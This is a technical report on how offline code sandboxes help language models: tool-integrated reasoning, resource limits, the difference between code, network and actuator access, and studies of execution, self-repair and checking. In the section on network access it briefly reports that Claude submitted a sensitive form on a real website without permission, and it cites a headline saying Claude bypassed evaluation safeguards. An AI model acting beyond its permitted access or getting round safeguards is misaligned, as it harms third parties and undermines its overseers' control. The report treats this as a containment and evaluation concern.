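# What Language Models Gain from Running Code Offline

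## What an offline code sandbox gives a model and what it withholds

A code sandbox is an isolated computer on which a language model can run programs and keep files. AI companies offer sandboxes to their customers, and researchers use them to test what models can do. An offline sandbox has no network connection, so programs inside it cannot load web pages, send messages or reach other machines. Programs can still calculate, run simulations, search files and check proposed answers, and the model can report the results in its reply.

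### The run-and-read loop

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word piece typically a few characters long. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software then picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the end and feeds the longer text back in. A 300-word reply takes roughly 400 rounds. The network contains no separate calculator, so any intermediate result must either be computed in a single pass through the network or already be in the text.

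To run code, a model needs a harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, relays their output and sets its limits. The harness first adds a description of the available tools to the model's input. When the model writes a command in the agreed format, the harness pauses generation and sends the command to the sandbox. It then appends whatever the program prints to the text, and the model resumes generating. The model processes this output like any other tokens in its input. Researchers call this alternation between writing text and running code tool-integrated reasoning.

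Suppose a person asks for the sum of the digits of 2^100. The model writes one line of Python:

`print(sum(int(d) for d in str(2**100)))`

The sandbox computes the power, which is 1267650600228229401496703205376, splits it into 31 digits, adds them up and prints 115. The harness appends "115" to the text. The model reads it and answers that the sum is 115. The 31-digit number never enters the model's text, because the program doesn't print it.

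This loop can go wrong in two ways. If the model leaves out `str`, Python stops with an error because it cannot step through a whole number digit by digit. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the manual for the sandbox that the company offers with its Claude models, a command returns its printed output, any error messages and a code that is zero for success. The model could then read the error and fix the line. But if it types `2**10` by mistake, the program runs without an error and prints the wrong answer, 7. The sandbox guarantees that the computer carried out the program as written, but the model still has to make sure that the program answers the question.

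Most tasks take more than one round. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the loop as an algorithm. On each turn, the model generates a tool call, the sandbox executes it, and the harness adds the call and its result to the history. The loop ends when the model calls a tool named "finish" or reaches the turn limit, and the harness then collects the answer from a file in an agreed location. The model's only other tools are a terminal for running commands and a file editor. The terminal matters most because the model can use it to build further tools as it needs them.

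The model also decides whether to run code. According to Anthropic, Claude runs code for requests such as data analysis, simulation, and arithmetic that is long or must be precise, but answers simple sums and factual questions directly. In borderline cases, Anthropic advises users to ask explicitly for Claude to check with code.

The model runs outside the sandbox, and its commands execute inside. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built its testing software, Inspect, this way. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect also stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in at the model's request. A small sandbox therefore limits the programs a model can run but doesn't make the model itself smaller. A separate limit, the token budget, caps how much text the model may read and write on one task.

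### What the sandbox contains

A sandbox supplies processor time, memory, disk space, installed software and whatever files the user has uploaded. The amounts can be modest. These were the limits of Anthropic's hosted sandbox in September 2026:

| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
| Processor | 1 CPU |
| Memory | 5 GiB |
| Disk | 5 GiB |
| Running time | A maximum per command; also 90 seconds per block of Python in the mode where code can call other tools |
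| Lifetime | 30 days from creation |
| Software | Linux, Python 3.11 and a fixed set of libraries |
| Internet | None |

That is less than an ordinary laptop has, but one modern processor core performs billions of elementary operations a second, far more than a model can do by writing out its steps. Anthropic charges five US cents an hour for each container, its name for one such isolated machine, after a free monthly allowance of 1,550 hours. Other providers set different limits. OpenAI lets developers choose between 1 and 64 GB of memory for its Code Interpreter tool, but its containers expire after 20 minutes without use.

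The installed software matters as much as the hardware. Anthropic's container includes libraries for statistics, machine learning, exact algebra, high-precision arithmetic, plotting, and reading spreadsheets and PDF files. A model can therefore run a regression or a numerical solver by calling a tested routine in a line or two instead of writing its own.

Files let the model keep information outside its own text. A user can upload a spreadsheet, a set of images or a folder of documents, and a program can process all of it without the model reading every line. Cheng and colleagues describe a model that had to extract facts from industry reports that were more than 100,000 tokens long. It searched them for a keyword, read the passages around the matches and wrote a script to extract the rest. Files also last from one request to the next if the developer reuses the same container, so a model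 can save a half-finished calculation and return to it.

Anthropic's system makes the files that a command places in one designated output directory available for download, and everything else stays in the container. The user receives these files and the model's written reply, which together form the answer channel.

### What it withholds

An offline sandbox has no access to live information. The model has only what it learned in training, what the user wrote and what is in the files. Code cannot determine today's exchange rate, whether a particular server is running, or what a laboratory measured last week unless someone supplied the answer. The sandbox also has no accounts to log in to or other machines to control.

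A model in an offline sandbox also can't download new software. Cheng and colleagues gave their sandbox an internet connection, and in one chemistry task the model had to predict properties of molecules from compound names alone. It downloaded a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures, along with the Java software needed to run it. Neither download would work in Anthropic's container, where only the pre-installed libraries are available. A model there would have to write its own converter or work out the structures from what it learned in training. It might manage that for simple compounds, but it would make more errors and use more tokens.

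### Running code, having a network and acting on the world

Giving a model "tools" or "a computer" combines at least three permissions, though people often speak of it as one. The model can run code, its system can have a network connection, and it can have actuators, which are means of acting directly on the world, such as a network connection, an account or a robot.

Providers already treat the first two as separate settings. In the sandboxes that OpenAI hosts for software agents, a developer can allow, restrict or block outbound network access, and the model can run programs in every case. Access is allowed by default, so a sandbox is not necessarily offline. UK AISI's guidance on isolation makes a similar division, with separate ratings for the tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects its host machine, and what the model can reach over a network.

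A system can also be online while its sandbox is offline, so whether a model is cut off from the internet depends on all of its tools. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the sandbox covers the commands the model runs in a terminal, but Anthropic notes that the built-in tools for searching and fetching web pages run outside it under separate rules. A developer who limits the sandbox to a few approved websites has therefore not limited the fetching tool. Similarly, the hosted container has no internet access, but a developer can give Claude web search alongside it.

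World access here means any way for a model to observe or change things outside the sandbox other than by answering its user. A model with an offline code sandbox lacks world access only if no other tool in the system provides it, and the rest of this report covers systems where none does.

A network and an actuator are harder to separate, because most network connections let a model both read and act. Fetching a web page sends a request to someone else's machine, and the page may contain a form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The same month, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses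 safeguards*, and OpenAI moved frontier training and evaluation into offline environments, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Running code, observing the world and acting on it are separate abilities, and a model can have one without another. A model that receives a nightly copy of a news archive can observe the world, with some delay, but cannot change it. A model whose only tool is a button that sends prewritten emails can act without running any code. A model in an offline sandbox can run any program that fits on the machine, but it can affect the world only through a person who reads its answer and decides what to do with it.

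### What there is to measure

The benefit of a sandbox is a difference between two performances by the same model. Capability amplification here means what a model can do with the sandbox minus what it can do without it:

amplification = score with the sandbox − score without it

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the phrase differently in *Capability amplification* (2016). He meant a training proposal in which people turn a weak system into a stronger one, typically by running it many times with more computation.

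The result of the subtraction depends on what else changes between the two runs. A model with a sandbox often gets many turns to write, and some of its gain may come from the extra text. Holding the token budget equal would remove that possibility. The result also applies only to one model, one set of tasks and one sandbox. Cheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a sandbox that had internet access, so their figures include whatever the models gained by downloading things. The difference can also be zero or negative, since a weak model can waste its turns on programs that don't help.

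Scoring needs a rule for what counts as right. For many tasks this is a checking program, code that decides or scores whether a candidate answer is correct. Since a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

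so a model that solves a problem one time in five has a pass@5 of about 67 percent. Whether that is worth anything in practice depends on somebody, or some program, being able to tell which of the five attempts is the good one. A sandbox can help with that if the model can write or run a suitable check.

How much an offline sandbox improves a model's performance, and on which kinds of task, matters for safety as well as usefulness. In a dangerous-capability assessment, testers ask whether a model could do serious harm or help a person do it. They try to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. If a sandbox helps a great deal, a test without one will underestimate what the model can do.

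The other claim to be tested is that removing a model's actuators, its means of acting on the world, does not limit what it can compute and hand to a person. It does limit what the model can do, since a model without a network connection can't send an email. The digit sum fits the claim well, because no step needed anything from outside the machine. The chemistry task fits less well. The model had no need to change anything in the world, but it got software through the network connection, so cutting that connection would have taken away part of what it computed with.

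## Exact calculation and long computations

When a language model multiplies two long numbers in text, it writes out the working and picks each digit from a probability distribution. Any digit can be wrong, and later digits depend on earlier ones, so a wrong answer becomes more likely as the calculation gets longer. A program that multiplies the same numbers uses the processor's arithmetic circuits, which almost never make mistakes.

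### Why written-out calculations go wrong

Suppose a calculation has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, the errors are independent, and a single error spoils the result. The chance of a correct answer is then

p × p × … × p = p^n

A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time at each step completes 1,000 steps correctly with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. Over 10,000 steps, its chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to show that a model with accuracy p per step can complete ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps correctly half the time. That is 693 steps at 99.9 percent accuracy and 6,931 steps at 99.99 percent, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer calculation.

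The formula is only a rough guide. The same paper finds that a model's accuracy changes over the course of a long task, and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, so the length of a text overstates how many places a model can go wrong. This is a good objection for essays but a weaker one for arithmetic, where nearly every digit has to be right. Even in arithmetic, though, n should be the number of steps that matter rather than the number of tokens.

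If a model works through n steps itself and gets each one right with independent probability p, its chance of a correct answer is p^n. If it instead writes a program that is correct with probability q, its chance is q, whether the loop runs ten times or ten million times. For short calculations, q can be lower than p^n. Three steps at 99.9 percent each succeed 99.7 percent of the time, so working through them is more reliable than writing a program that is correct 95 percent of the time.

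This account predicts that the benefit comes from running the program, and that merely writing one should help little. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, tested exactly that. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting, graph algorithms and optimisation, and had each model answer in three ways:

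| How the model got its answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoned in ordinary language, with code forbidden | 17.21% |
| Wrote a Python program and worked through it in text | 17.37% |
| Wrote the program and let Python run it | 48.84% |

Writing the solution as code made no measurable difference to accuracy, but running the code raised it by 31 percentage points. Only real execution gave the right answer in 33.08 percent of cases, compared with 1.61 percent where only the model's own simulation did. The gap widened with problem size, as the p^n argument predicts.

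Most of the models were small or old by 2026 standards, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stronger models would probably do better in text alone and gain less from running code on the same problems. Even with execution, about half the answers were wrong, because the programs were incorrect, crashed or took too long.

### From single programs to a running exchange

Two methods from 2022, Program-Aided Language Models and Program of Thoughts, established the basic approach, in which the model writes one Python program for a mathematics problem and the interpreter's result becomes the answer. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* that the model writes this program in a single pass and cannot respond to the result. It therefore cannot fix a program that crashes or prints something absurd.

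Tool-integrated reasoning, in which a model reads the output of its code and continues, has replaced this. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, credit a 2023 system called ToRA with pioneering it for mathematics. By 2025, several groups were using reinforcement learning to train models for this loop. The model attempts many problems with a live interpreter, a program checks its final answers against the known answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a more recent training recipe in which the interpreter also keeps its variables in memory between calls.

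### Lin and Xu's two theorems

Long calculations in text are unreliable. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) argue that code does more than let a model use its existing abilities more efficiently, and they offer two theorems in support.

They start from a limit on reinforcement learning. A model's support, for a given prompt, is the set of all texts that it has some chance of producing:

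supp(p) = { y : p(y|x) > 0 }

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model writes the complete text y when given the prompt x. Reinforcement learning can only reward texts that the model produces, so if a correct solution has probability zero, training will never find it. Earlier researchers called this restriction the "invisible leash".

In practice a language model gives almost every token some tiny probability, so its support includes practically every text, right or wrong. Lin and Xu therefore use the empirical support, which keeps only texts whose probability reaches some threshold ε, such as one in a million:

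supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y|x) ≥ ε }

Their first theorem states that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of a text-only model is strictly smaller than that of the same model with a tool. The proof has two parts. A model with a tool can decline to use it, so it can still write anything that the text-only model can. To show that it can also write something more, Lin and Xu use a random oracle. This is an imaginary box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and repeats the same string whenever it gets that input again. Suppose a solution y* needs the box's output for x. The model with the tool asks the box. The text-only model has to guess all m bits, so

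q_text(y*|x) = p_tool(y*|x) × 2^−m

For m = 256, the extra factor is about 10^−77. If a threshold lies between the two probabilities, only the solution that uses the tool meets it.

The second theorem concerns token cost, which Lin and Xu define as everything that has to fit in the model's context: the prompt, the model's own text, and the tool's input and output. They treat all solutions that use the same algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is in the feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out within B tokens. A model working in text has to write out every repetition of a loop, so the cost grows with the size of the problem, while a program for the same loop stays the same length. For a large enough problem, only the program fits within the budget.

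Their main illustration is a check that a model must apply to ten million numbers. To make it concrete, take the question of how many whole numbers up to ten million have the same digit sum as their own square. (Nine does, because 9² = 81 and 8 + 1 = 9.) One line of Python counts them:

`print(sum(sum(map(int,str(n)))==sum(map(int,str(n*n))) for n in range(1,10**7+1)))`

The program takes a few dozen tokens to write, and an ordinary processor core should finish running it in about a minute. A model working in text would have to write out the number, its square and two sums for each check, which takes perhaps 30 tokens. Ten million checks would take 300 million tokens. Lin and Xu allowed their models 16,384 tokens per answer, enough for about 550 checks. Accuracy would be just as large an obstacle, since a 50 percent chance of getting every check right requires an error rate below one in 14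 million checks.

Mathematical insight can shorten a calculation done in text. A number and its digit sum leave the same remainder when divided by 9, which rules out seven of every nine candidates here but still leaves 2.2 million. For some questions, insight removes the loop altogether. For example, dividing ten million by 7 and rounding down gives the number of multiples of 7 up to ten million, which is 1,428,571. Code helps most when no such shortcut exists or the model doesn't find it.

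### How much the theorems prove

The random-oracle proof is correct about random oracles, but a Python interpreter isn't one. A random oracle's outputs follow no rule, so no program can calculate them. Python could only look them up in a table already stored in the sandbox. The proof describes a tool that supplies information the model lacks, which fits a search engine much better than a calculator. Lin and Xu extend the argument to search engines in an appendix, but an offline sandbox has no search engine.

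Lin and Xu name SHA-256, a widely used hash function, as a practical counterpart to the oracle. A hash function turns any input into a short string that looks random, but the SHA-256 algorithm is published, so a model could write out every step. Hashing a short message takes a little over 2,000 additions, rotations and logical operations on 32-bit numbers. At 99.9 percent accuracy per operation, the model would get the right hash roughly one time in ten. At 99 percent, it would succeed about once in ten billion attempts, which is too rare to be useful but still far better than the 2^−256 chance of guessing the hash. For a real hash function, the chance of success when working in text therefore follows p^n, not 2^−m.

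The other half of the proof also has a small gap. A model that never calls its tool can write everything the text-only model can, with the same probabilities. But a model that calls the tool half the time writes its text-only solutions less often, and some of them could fall below the threshold, so a model can lose some solutions by using the tool while gaining others.

The second theorem is closer to what a sandbox does, but its wording needs a correction. In the proof, the problem size depends on the token budget, so the proof supports only the claim that for every budget, some problems are too large to work through in text but not too large for a program. The theorem as stated makes the stronger claim that one problem size defeats a text-only model under any budget, which can't be right because a large enough budget covers any fixed problem.

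Even this claim needs two conditions. First, the program stays short only if the model doesn't have to write out the data. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations, which has a million coefficients and can be solved with a single call to a numerical library. If the coefficients are in an uploaded file, the model only has to write the call, but if it must type them in, it will run out of tokens before Python starts. Second, the program has to finish. A loop over 2^100 candidates is as short to write as a loop over ten million, but at a billion checks a second it would take about 40 trillion years to run.

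A more general result comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer that answers immediately passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard conjectures, it can't reliably solve some simple step-by-step problems as they grow, such as deciding whether one point can be reached from another in a network of one-way links.

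Writing intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, changes this. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer writing t tokens can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, sketches the constructions. The generated tokens record the machine's state and what it has written on its tape. The transformer adds up the machine's earlier movements to find its current position on the tape, then carries out the next step. With no limit on the length of the text, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and hence any Python program.

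Merrill and Sabharwal also proved an upper limit on what chain of thought can do. For an input of length n, an ordinary computer can reproduce t steps of chain of thought in roughly t² + n² steps, so a model cannot use t tokens of text to solve a problem that takes a computer much longer than that. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) showed in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that if a model is allowed r(n) steps, where r(n) is at least n, then raising the allowance to r(n)^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, always makes new problems solvable. This is a sounder version of Lin and Xu's point about budgets, because the allowance grows with the problem size.

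These results apply to idealised transformers with a simplified form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens) and numerical precision that increases with the length of the text. They show that suitable network weights exist, but not that training would find them or that a real model would never make a mistake. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for so many steps is probably intractable in practice.

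In principle, code adds no new kind of calculation, because a model could do the same work by writing a long enough text without errors. But code can be so much cheaper and more reliable that the written alternative is impractical. For example, 300 million tokens of digit sums would be too expensive to generate, and the total would be hard to trust. Neither a longer text nor a faster processor can supply missing information, such as what a random oracle would return.

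### Measured gains with Python

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems. They compared it with a text-only model on three sets of competition problems. AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school students, has 30 problems in each year's set. Omni-MATH-512 contains the 512 hardest problems from an olympiad-level collection that software can grade reliably.

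| Problem set | pass@1, text | pass@1, Python | pass@256, text | pass@256, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Python seems to do more than make the model more consistent, because the text-only model did not fully catch up when it got 256 attempts at each problem. On AIME it partly caught up, and the remaining gaps are only two and three problems. On the much larger Omni-MATH set, the gap fell only from 15.4 points to 13.7. With 256 attempts, 15.4 percent of the Omni-MATH problems were solved only by the model with Python and 1.8 percent only by the model without it, so a model given a tool can fail on some problems it could solve without one.

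However, some of the gain may come from training rather than from Python. The model with Python had been through reinforcement learning, while Lin and Xu describe the text-only model in these tests simply as Qwen3-8B. They did train a text-only model in the same way, but apparently used it for other comparisons.

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the interpreter from that of training by testing another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before and after reinforcement learning, with and without code. Given enough attempts, the model solved the most problems before reinforcement learning, when it was simply prompted to use Python. This is good evidence that the interpreter itself widens the range of problems a model can solve. After reinforcement learning, the model did much worse without the interpreter than with it, so its text-only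 score would be a poor baseline for measuring what the tool adds.

Lin and Xu also asked whether Python helps only with problems that are mostly computation. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each Omni-MATH problem suits an algorithm, from 1 (essentially abstract) to 5 (solved directly by a textbook method). Python helped most on problems rated 4 or above, but on those rated 2.5 or below, the model with Python still led by about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts. The ratings come from a single model, so the boundaries between the groups are uncertain. Bai and colleagues found less even gains across subjects. The gains were large in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but very small in geometry, where the hard part is usually finding the right construction.

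One of Lin and Xu's examples shows how an abstract problem can become a computation. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists. The model first worked out in text that, with x = a/(a + b), the polygon exists when

m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

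has a solution between 0 and 1 other than x = ½. It then wrote a program that tried all 10,000 pairs and looked for a change of sign, which indicates a solution. The program printed 940, the correct answer.

A person could solve this without a computer. The left side approaches nπ/6 at one end of the interval and mπ/6 at the other, and since its graph curves upwards throughout, a little more work shows that a solution exists exactly when one of n and m is below 6 and the other is above 6. That gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. The model needed enough geometry to set up the equation, but using Python meant it didn't need the rest of the argument. The program was slightly risky because a check for sign changes misses any pair whose graph crosses the target twice in the interval it examines. No such pair exists here, but the program did not show that.

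All these experiments used models far weaker than the best of 2026. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.2 percent on AIME 2025 with a code sandbox, so that contest can no longer show much difference for strong models. The argument about long computations still applies to strong models, but the computations must be longer for the effect to show.

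### What makes code-assisted reasoning effective

Access to Python alone is not enough. Hwang and colleagues gave five sets of competition problems to Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model. It averaged 65.0 percent when working in text and 62.6 percent when simply told to use Python, a difference well within the margin of error. They identify several ways models waste the interpreter. A model may finish the whole derivation in text and run code only to confirm it. It may also make an arithmetic mistake in text and copy the wrong number into its program, where Python cannot detect the error.

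To fix this, they trained the model to write a brief plan and then do everything else in code, so that every intermediate value comes from the interpreter. This version averaged 78.1 percent, up from 65.0, though much of the improvement presumably comes from training on mathematics problems in general. A fairer comparison is ASTER-4B, which other researchers trained from the same starting model to alternate between text and code. ASTER-4B scored 73.8 percent and used nearly twice as many tool calls.

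Li and colleagues found similar habits in larger models, which tended to calculate in text before turning to Python and then recheck Python's arithmetic in text. In one trained model, 68.2 percent of the code only verified results the model had already derived. The researchers edited 30 solutions by hand, inserting remarks where the model should have switched to code or accepted a result, and began training a second model on them. The second model's average accuracy was about the same as the first's (81.3 versus 81.8 percent), and on AIME 2024 it used 40 to 50 percent fewer tokens for comparable results.

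A program can be wrong even when Python does its arithmetic correctly, and stronger models seem to check their programs more. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, compared three models of similar size on symbolic reasoning problems. The best of them, Qwen3-8B, abandoned a failing approach and tried another in 44 percent of its responses, compared with 9 and 7 percent for the other two. It also checked intermediate results and worked backwards from the goal more often.

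That is a correlation. When Payoungkhamdee and colleagues tried to train models in these habits, the results were mixed. Average scores on three mathematics sets rose from 44.7 to 49.5 percent for one model and from 51.6 to 52.8 percent for another. The average for Qwen3-8B, which already had the habits, fell from 74.0 to 65.6 percent. The researchers suspect that the new training examples, which were much shorter than the model's usual answers, disrupted reasoning that already worked.

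Bai and colleagues give a reason to check a program's output even when it runs without errors. They sorted 960 of their trained model's answers to AIME problems by whether the code had run without errors. Code had failed at some point in 39.4 percent of the correct answers, and all the code had run without errors in 36.0 percent of the incorrect ones. The model revised its code after a crash, but when a flawed program ran without errors, it tended to accept the output without further checks.

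## Testing and searching through its own answers

For many problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. For example, the smallest solution to x² − 61y² = 1 in positive whole numbers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. This would be very hard to guess, but Python can confirm it in a fraction of a second. A model with a sandbox can therefore test one answer and revise it until it passes, or produce many answers and keep those that pass.

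### What running code adds to rereading

Researchers call revision after a failed test self-repair. Suppose a user wants a function that recognises leap years, and the model writes:

`def leap(y): return y % 4 == 0`

The function is right about 2023 and 2024. It returns True for 1900, which is wrong because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If the model runs that case and detects the mistake, it can add the missing rule and test again.

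If the model had instead checked its line of code by rereading it, the same network that left out the century rule would have done the checking, and it could easily have missed the rule again. Python's output doesn't depend on the model's assumptions about what the code does. This matters most when those assumptions are wrong, for example about whether a library function counts from zero or from one. A single run will often expose such a mistake, which rereading is unlikely to reveal.

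However, the output True for 1900 looks wrong only to someone who knows 1900 was not a leap year. The expected answer has to come from the user's examples, from a definition such as the equation above, or from the model's own knowledge. Crashes are an exception because an error message shows that something is wrong even without an expected answer. That may be why the model that Bai and colleagues trained revised its code after crashes but tended to accept wrong output from programs that ran without crashing.

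The early research fits this account. As İşcan (2026) recounts in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside information could become less accurate. That year, Chen and colleagues gave models the results of running their programs, a method called self-debugging, and performance improved. Olausson and colleagues then accounted for the computation used in the extra turns and found that a model often did just as well when it used the same amount on new attempts.

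### Repairing a program or starting again

Olausson and colleagues had identified a flaw in the usual comparison. A second attempt may succeed by luck, even if the model learned nothing from the first failure, so a fair test has to compare repair with an equal number of fresh attempts. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran such a test and added a placebo, as in a drug trial. Three small coding models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, attempted 378 short Python tasks. Whenever a first program failed, the model got up to eight retries under one of four conditions. The table gives the share of tasks solved by the end:

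| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Also its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Also its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model solved 56.6 percent on its first attempts. Repair with the test output raised this by 12.2 points, while starting again raised it by 18.3. Comparing repair only with a single attempt would therefore make the test output seem more useful than it was. Verma attributes the difference to anchoring. A model that saw its failed program wrote nearly the same program again in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent when it started afresh.

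Running code was still essential in this experiment. Under all four conditions, the model's attempts were run against tests, and the retries ended when one passed. Without the tests, the model would have had up to nine programs and no good way to choose between them. Knowing whether an attempt was right or wrong helped, but the details in the test output added nothing that Verma could measure.

İşcan did find some value in the details. The study used 290 cases in which a very small model had failed a task eight times, and gave the model four more tries. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases. Showing the model its failed program solved only 8, but adding facts from running the program brought the number back to 26. Adding generic remarks instead solved 11. The facts therefore seem to have undone the harm of showing the failed program without making repair better than a fresh start. Even this is uncertain,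 because the advantage of facts over generic remarks reversed in a smaller separate sample.

Neither study provides much evidence about the best models of 2026. In Verma's data, seeing a failed program lowered the weakest model's score by 13.8 points but the strongest model's by only 1.9, because a better model's failed programs are a better starting point. İşcan also notes that feedback has been reported to help mainly with stronger models or models trained to use it. Repair also makes more sense on long tasks, where a 500-line program may need only one changed line.

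In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which are models that work on software through a series of commands, mostly in sandboxes without a network. They point out that the user pays again for all earlier output on every later turn, usually at a discount. This adds to the cost of a long repair session, while a fresh attempt starts with a short history.

### Tests that the model chooses itself

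Verma's tasks came with tests. In ordinary software work, a model often has to choose or write its own, and those tests can be wrong in the same way as the program. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much running tests helps in that situation. Two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, tried to fix 200 real bugs from open-source Python projects. They fixed 68.5 percent when told not to run the projects' code and 69.75 percent when they could run it freely.

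That difference is well within the margin of error, but the experiment could also have missed a real gain of a few points. The ban was also incomplete, since the agents kept a basic Python interpreter and Claude Code still got a usable test result on some bugs. When Lin and colleagues blocked its test commands outright on one set of 100 bugs, it fixed 63 instead of 67 and used 62 percent fewer tokens.

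Running tests helped so little partly because the agents often did not need it. In 54 to 66 percent of cases, they made a single edit and stopped. When their fixes did fail, 81 to 100 percent had already passed the tests the agent ran. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey, describes a related problem, in which a model writes faulty code along with faulty tests that agree with it. In the leap-year example, a model that doesn't know the century rule would write a test that expects True for 1900, and the wrong function would pass.

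One remedy is to work out the expected results carefully before writing any test. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, a system that makes a model do this. On a set of software problems, this step raised the share solved from 61 to 68 percent, although the model could run tests with or without it. The extra reasoning probably made the tests more likely to check the right thing.

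These results are compatible with the large gain Tong and colleagues measured. Their sandbox carried out long calculations, whereas a sandbox used for bug fixing mostly checks work that a strong model can do by reading the code.

### Many attempts and an imperfect check

If fresh attempts work as well as repairs, a model can make many fresh attempts instead. When each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent.

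This calculation applies to one problem at a time. An average success rate of 2 percent over a set of problems could mean that the model solves one problem in fifty on every attempt and never solves the others. In that case, extra attempts would not increase the number of problems solved.

Someone must also find the right answer among the hundred. On average there will be two right answers and 98 wrong ones. Suppose a checking program accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

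p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

For p = 2 percent and 100 attempts, the results on average are:

| Wrong answers the check accepts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 10% | 2 | 9.8 | 17% |

Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers are right, and a check accepts all of those but rejects nine out of ten wrong answers. About five out of six answers that pass the check are still wrong. A thousand attempts would give 20 right answers and 98 wrong ones, and more attempts would not change that proportion. With a better model that is right 20 percent of the time, 71 percent of the answers that pass the same check are right.

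Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, measured the error rates of a real check. They trained a model to translate mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify proofs. Lean's compiler reports any statement that breaks the language's rules, and the model revises the statement until it compiles. The compiler can't check whether the translation means the same as the original problem, so the researchers used two other language models to judge that.

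Separately, the two judges accepted 8.3 and 9.5 percent of wrong translations. When both had to accept a translation, the rate fell to 5.8 percent. If their mistakes had been independent, the rate would have been only about 0.8 percent, so they must often have made the same ones. Requiring both to accept also reduced the share of correct translations accepted, from 68 or 74 percent to 60 percent.

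In this test, 84 percent of the translations that both judges accepted were right. If only 2 percent of the candidates had been right, with the same error rates, about 17 percent of the accepted translations would have been right. A checker's accuracy on one collection of answers is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it on a much harder problem, where few candidates are right.

Guo and colleagues also scored their finished model with the same checks it had used to revise its answers. This favours the model over its rivals, although the team reports that human reviewers confirmed its lead. A second check is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first, and running code can provide such a check where another language model may not.

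### Searching by rewriting programs

A search can build on partial success only if its check scores answers instead of just accepting or rejecting them. In evolutionary search, the harness keeps a collection of programs with their scores. It prompts a model to write changed versions of some of the better ones, runs and scores these, and adds the good ones to the collection. After thousands of rounds, the best program may be far better than anything the model would write in one attempt.

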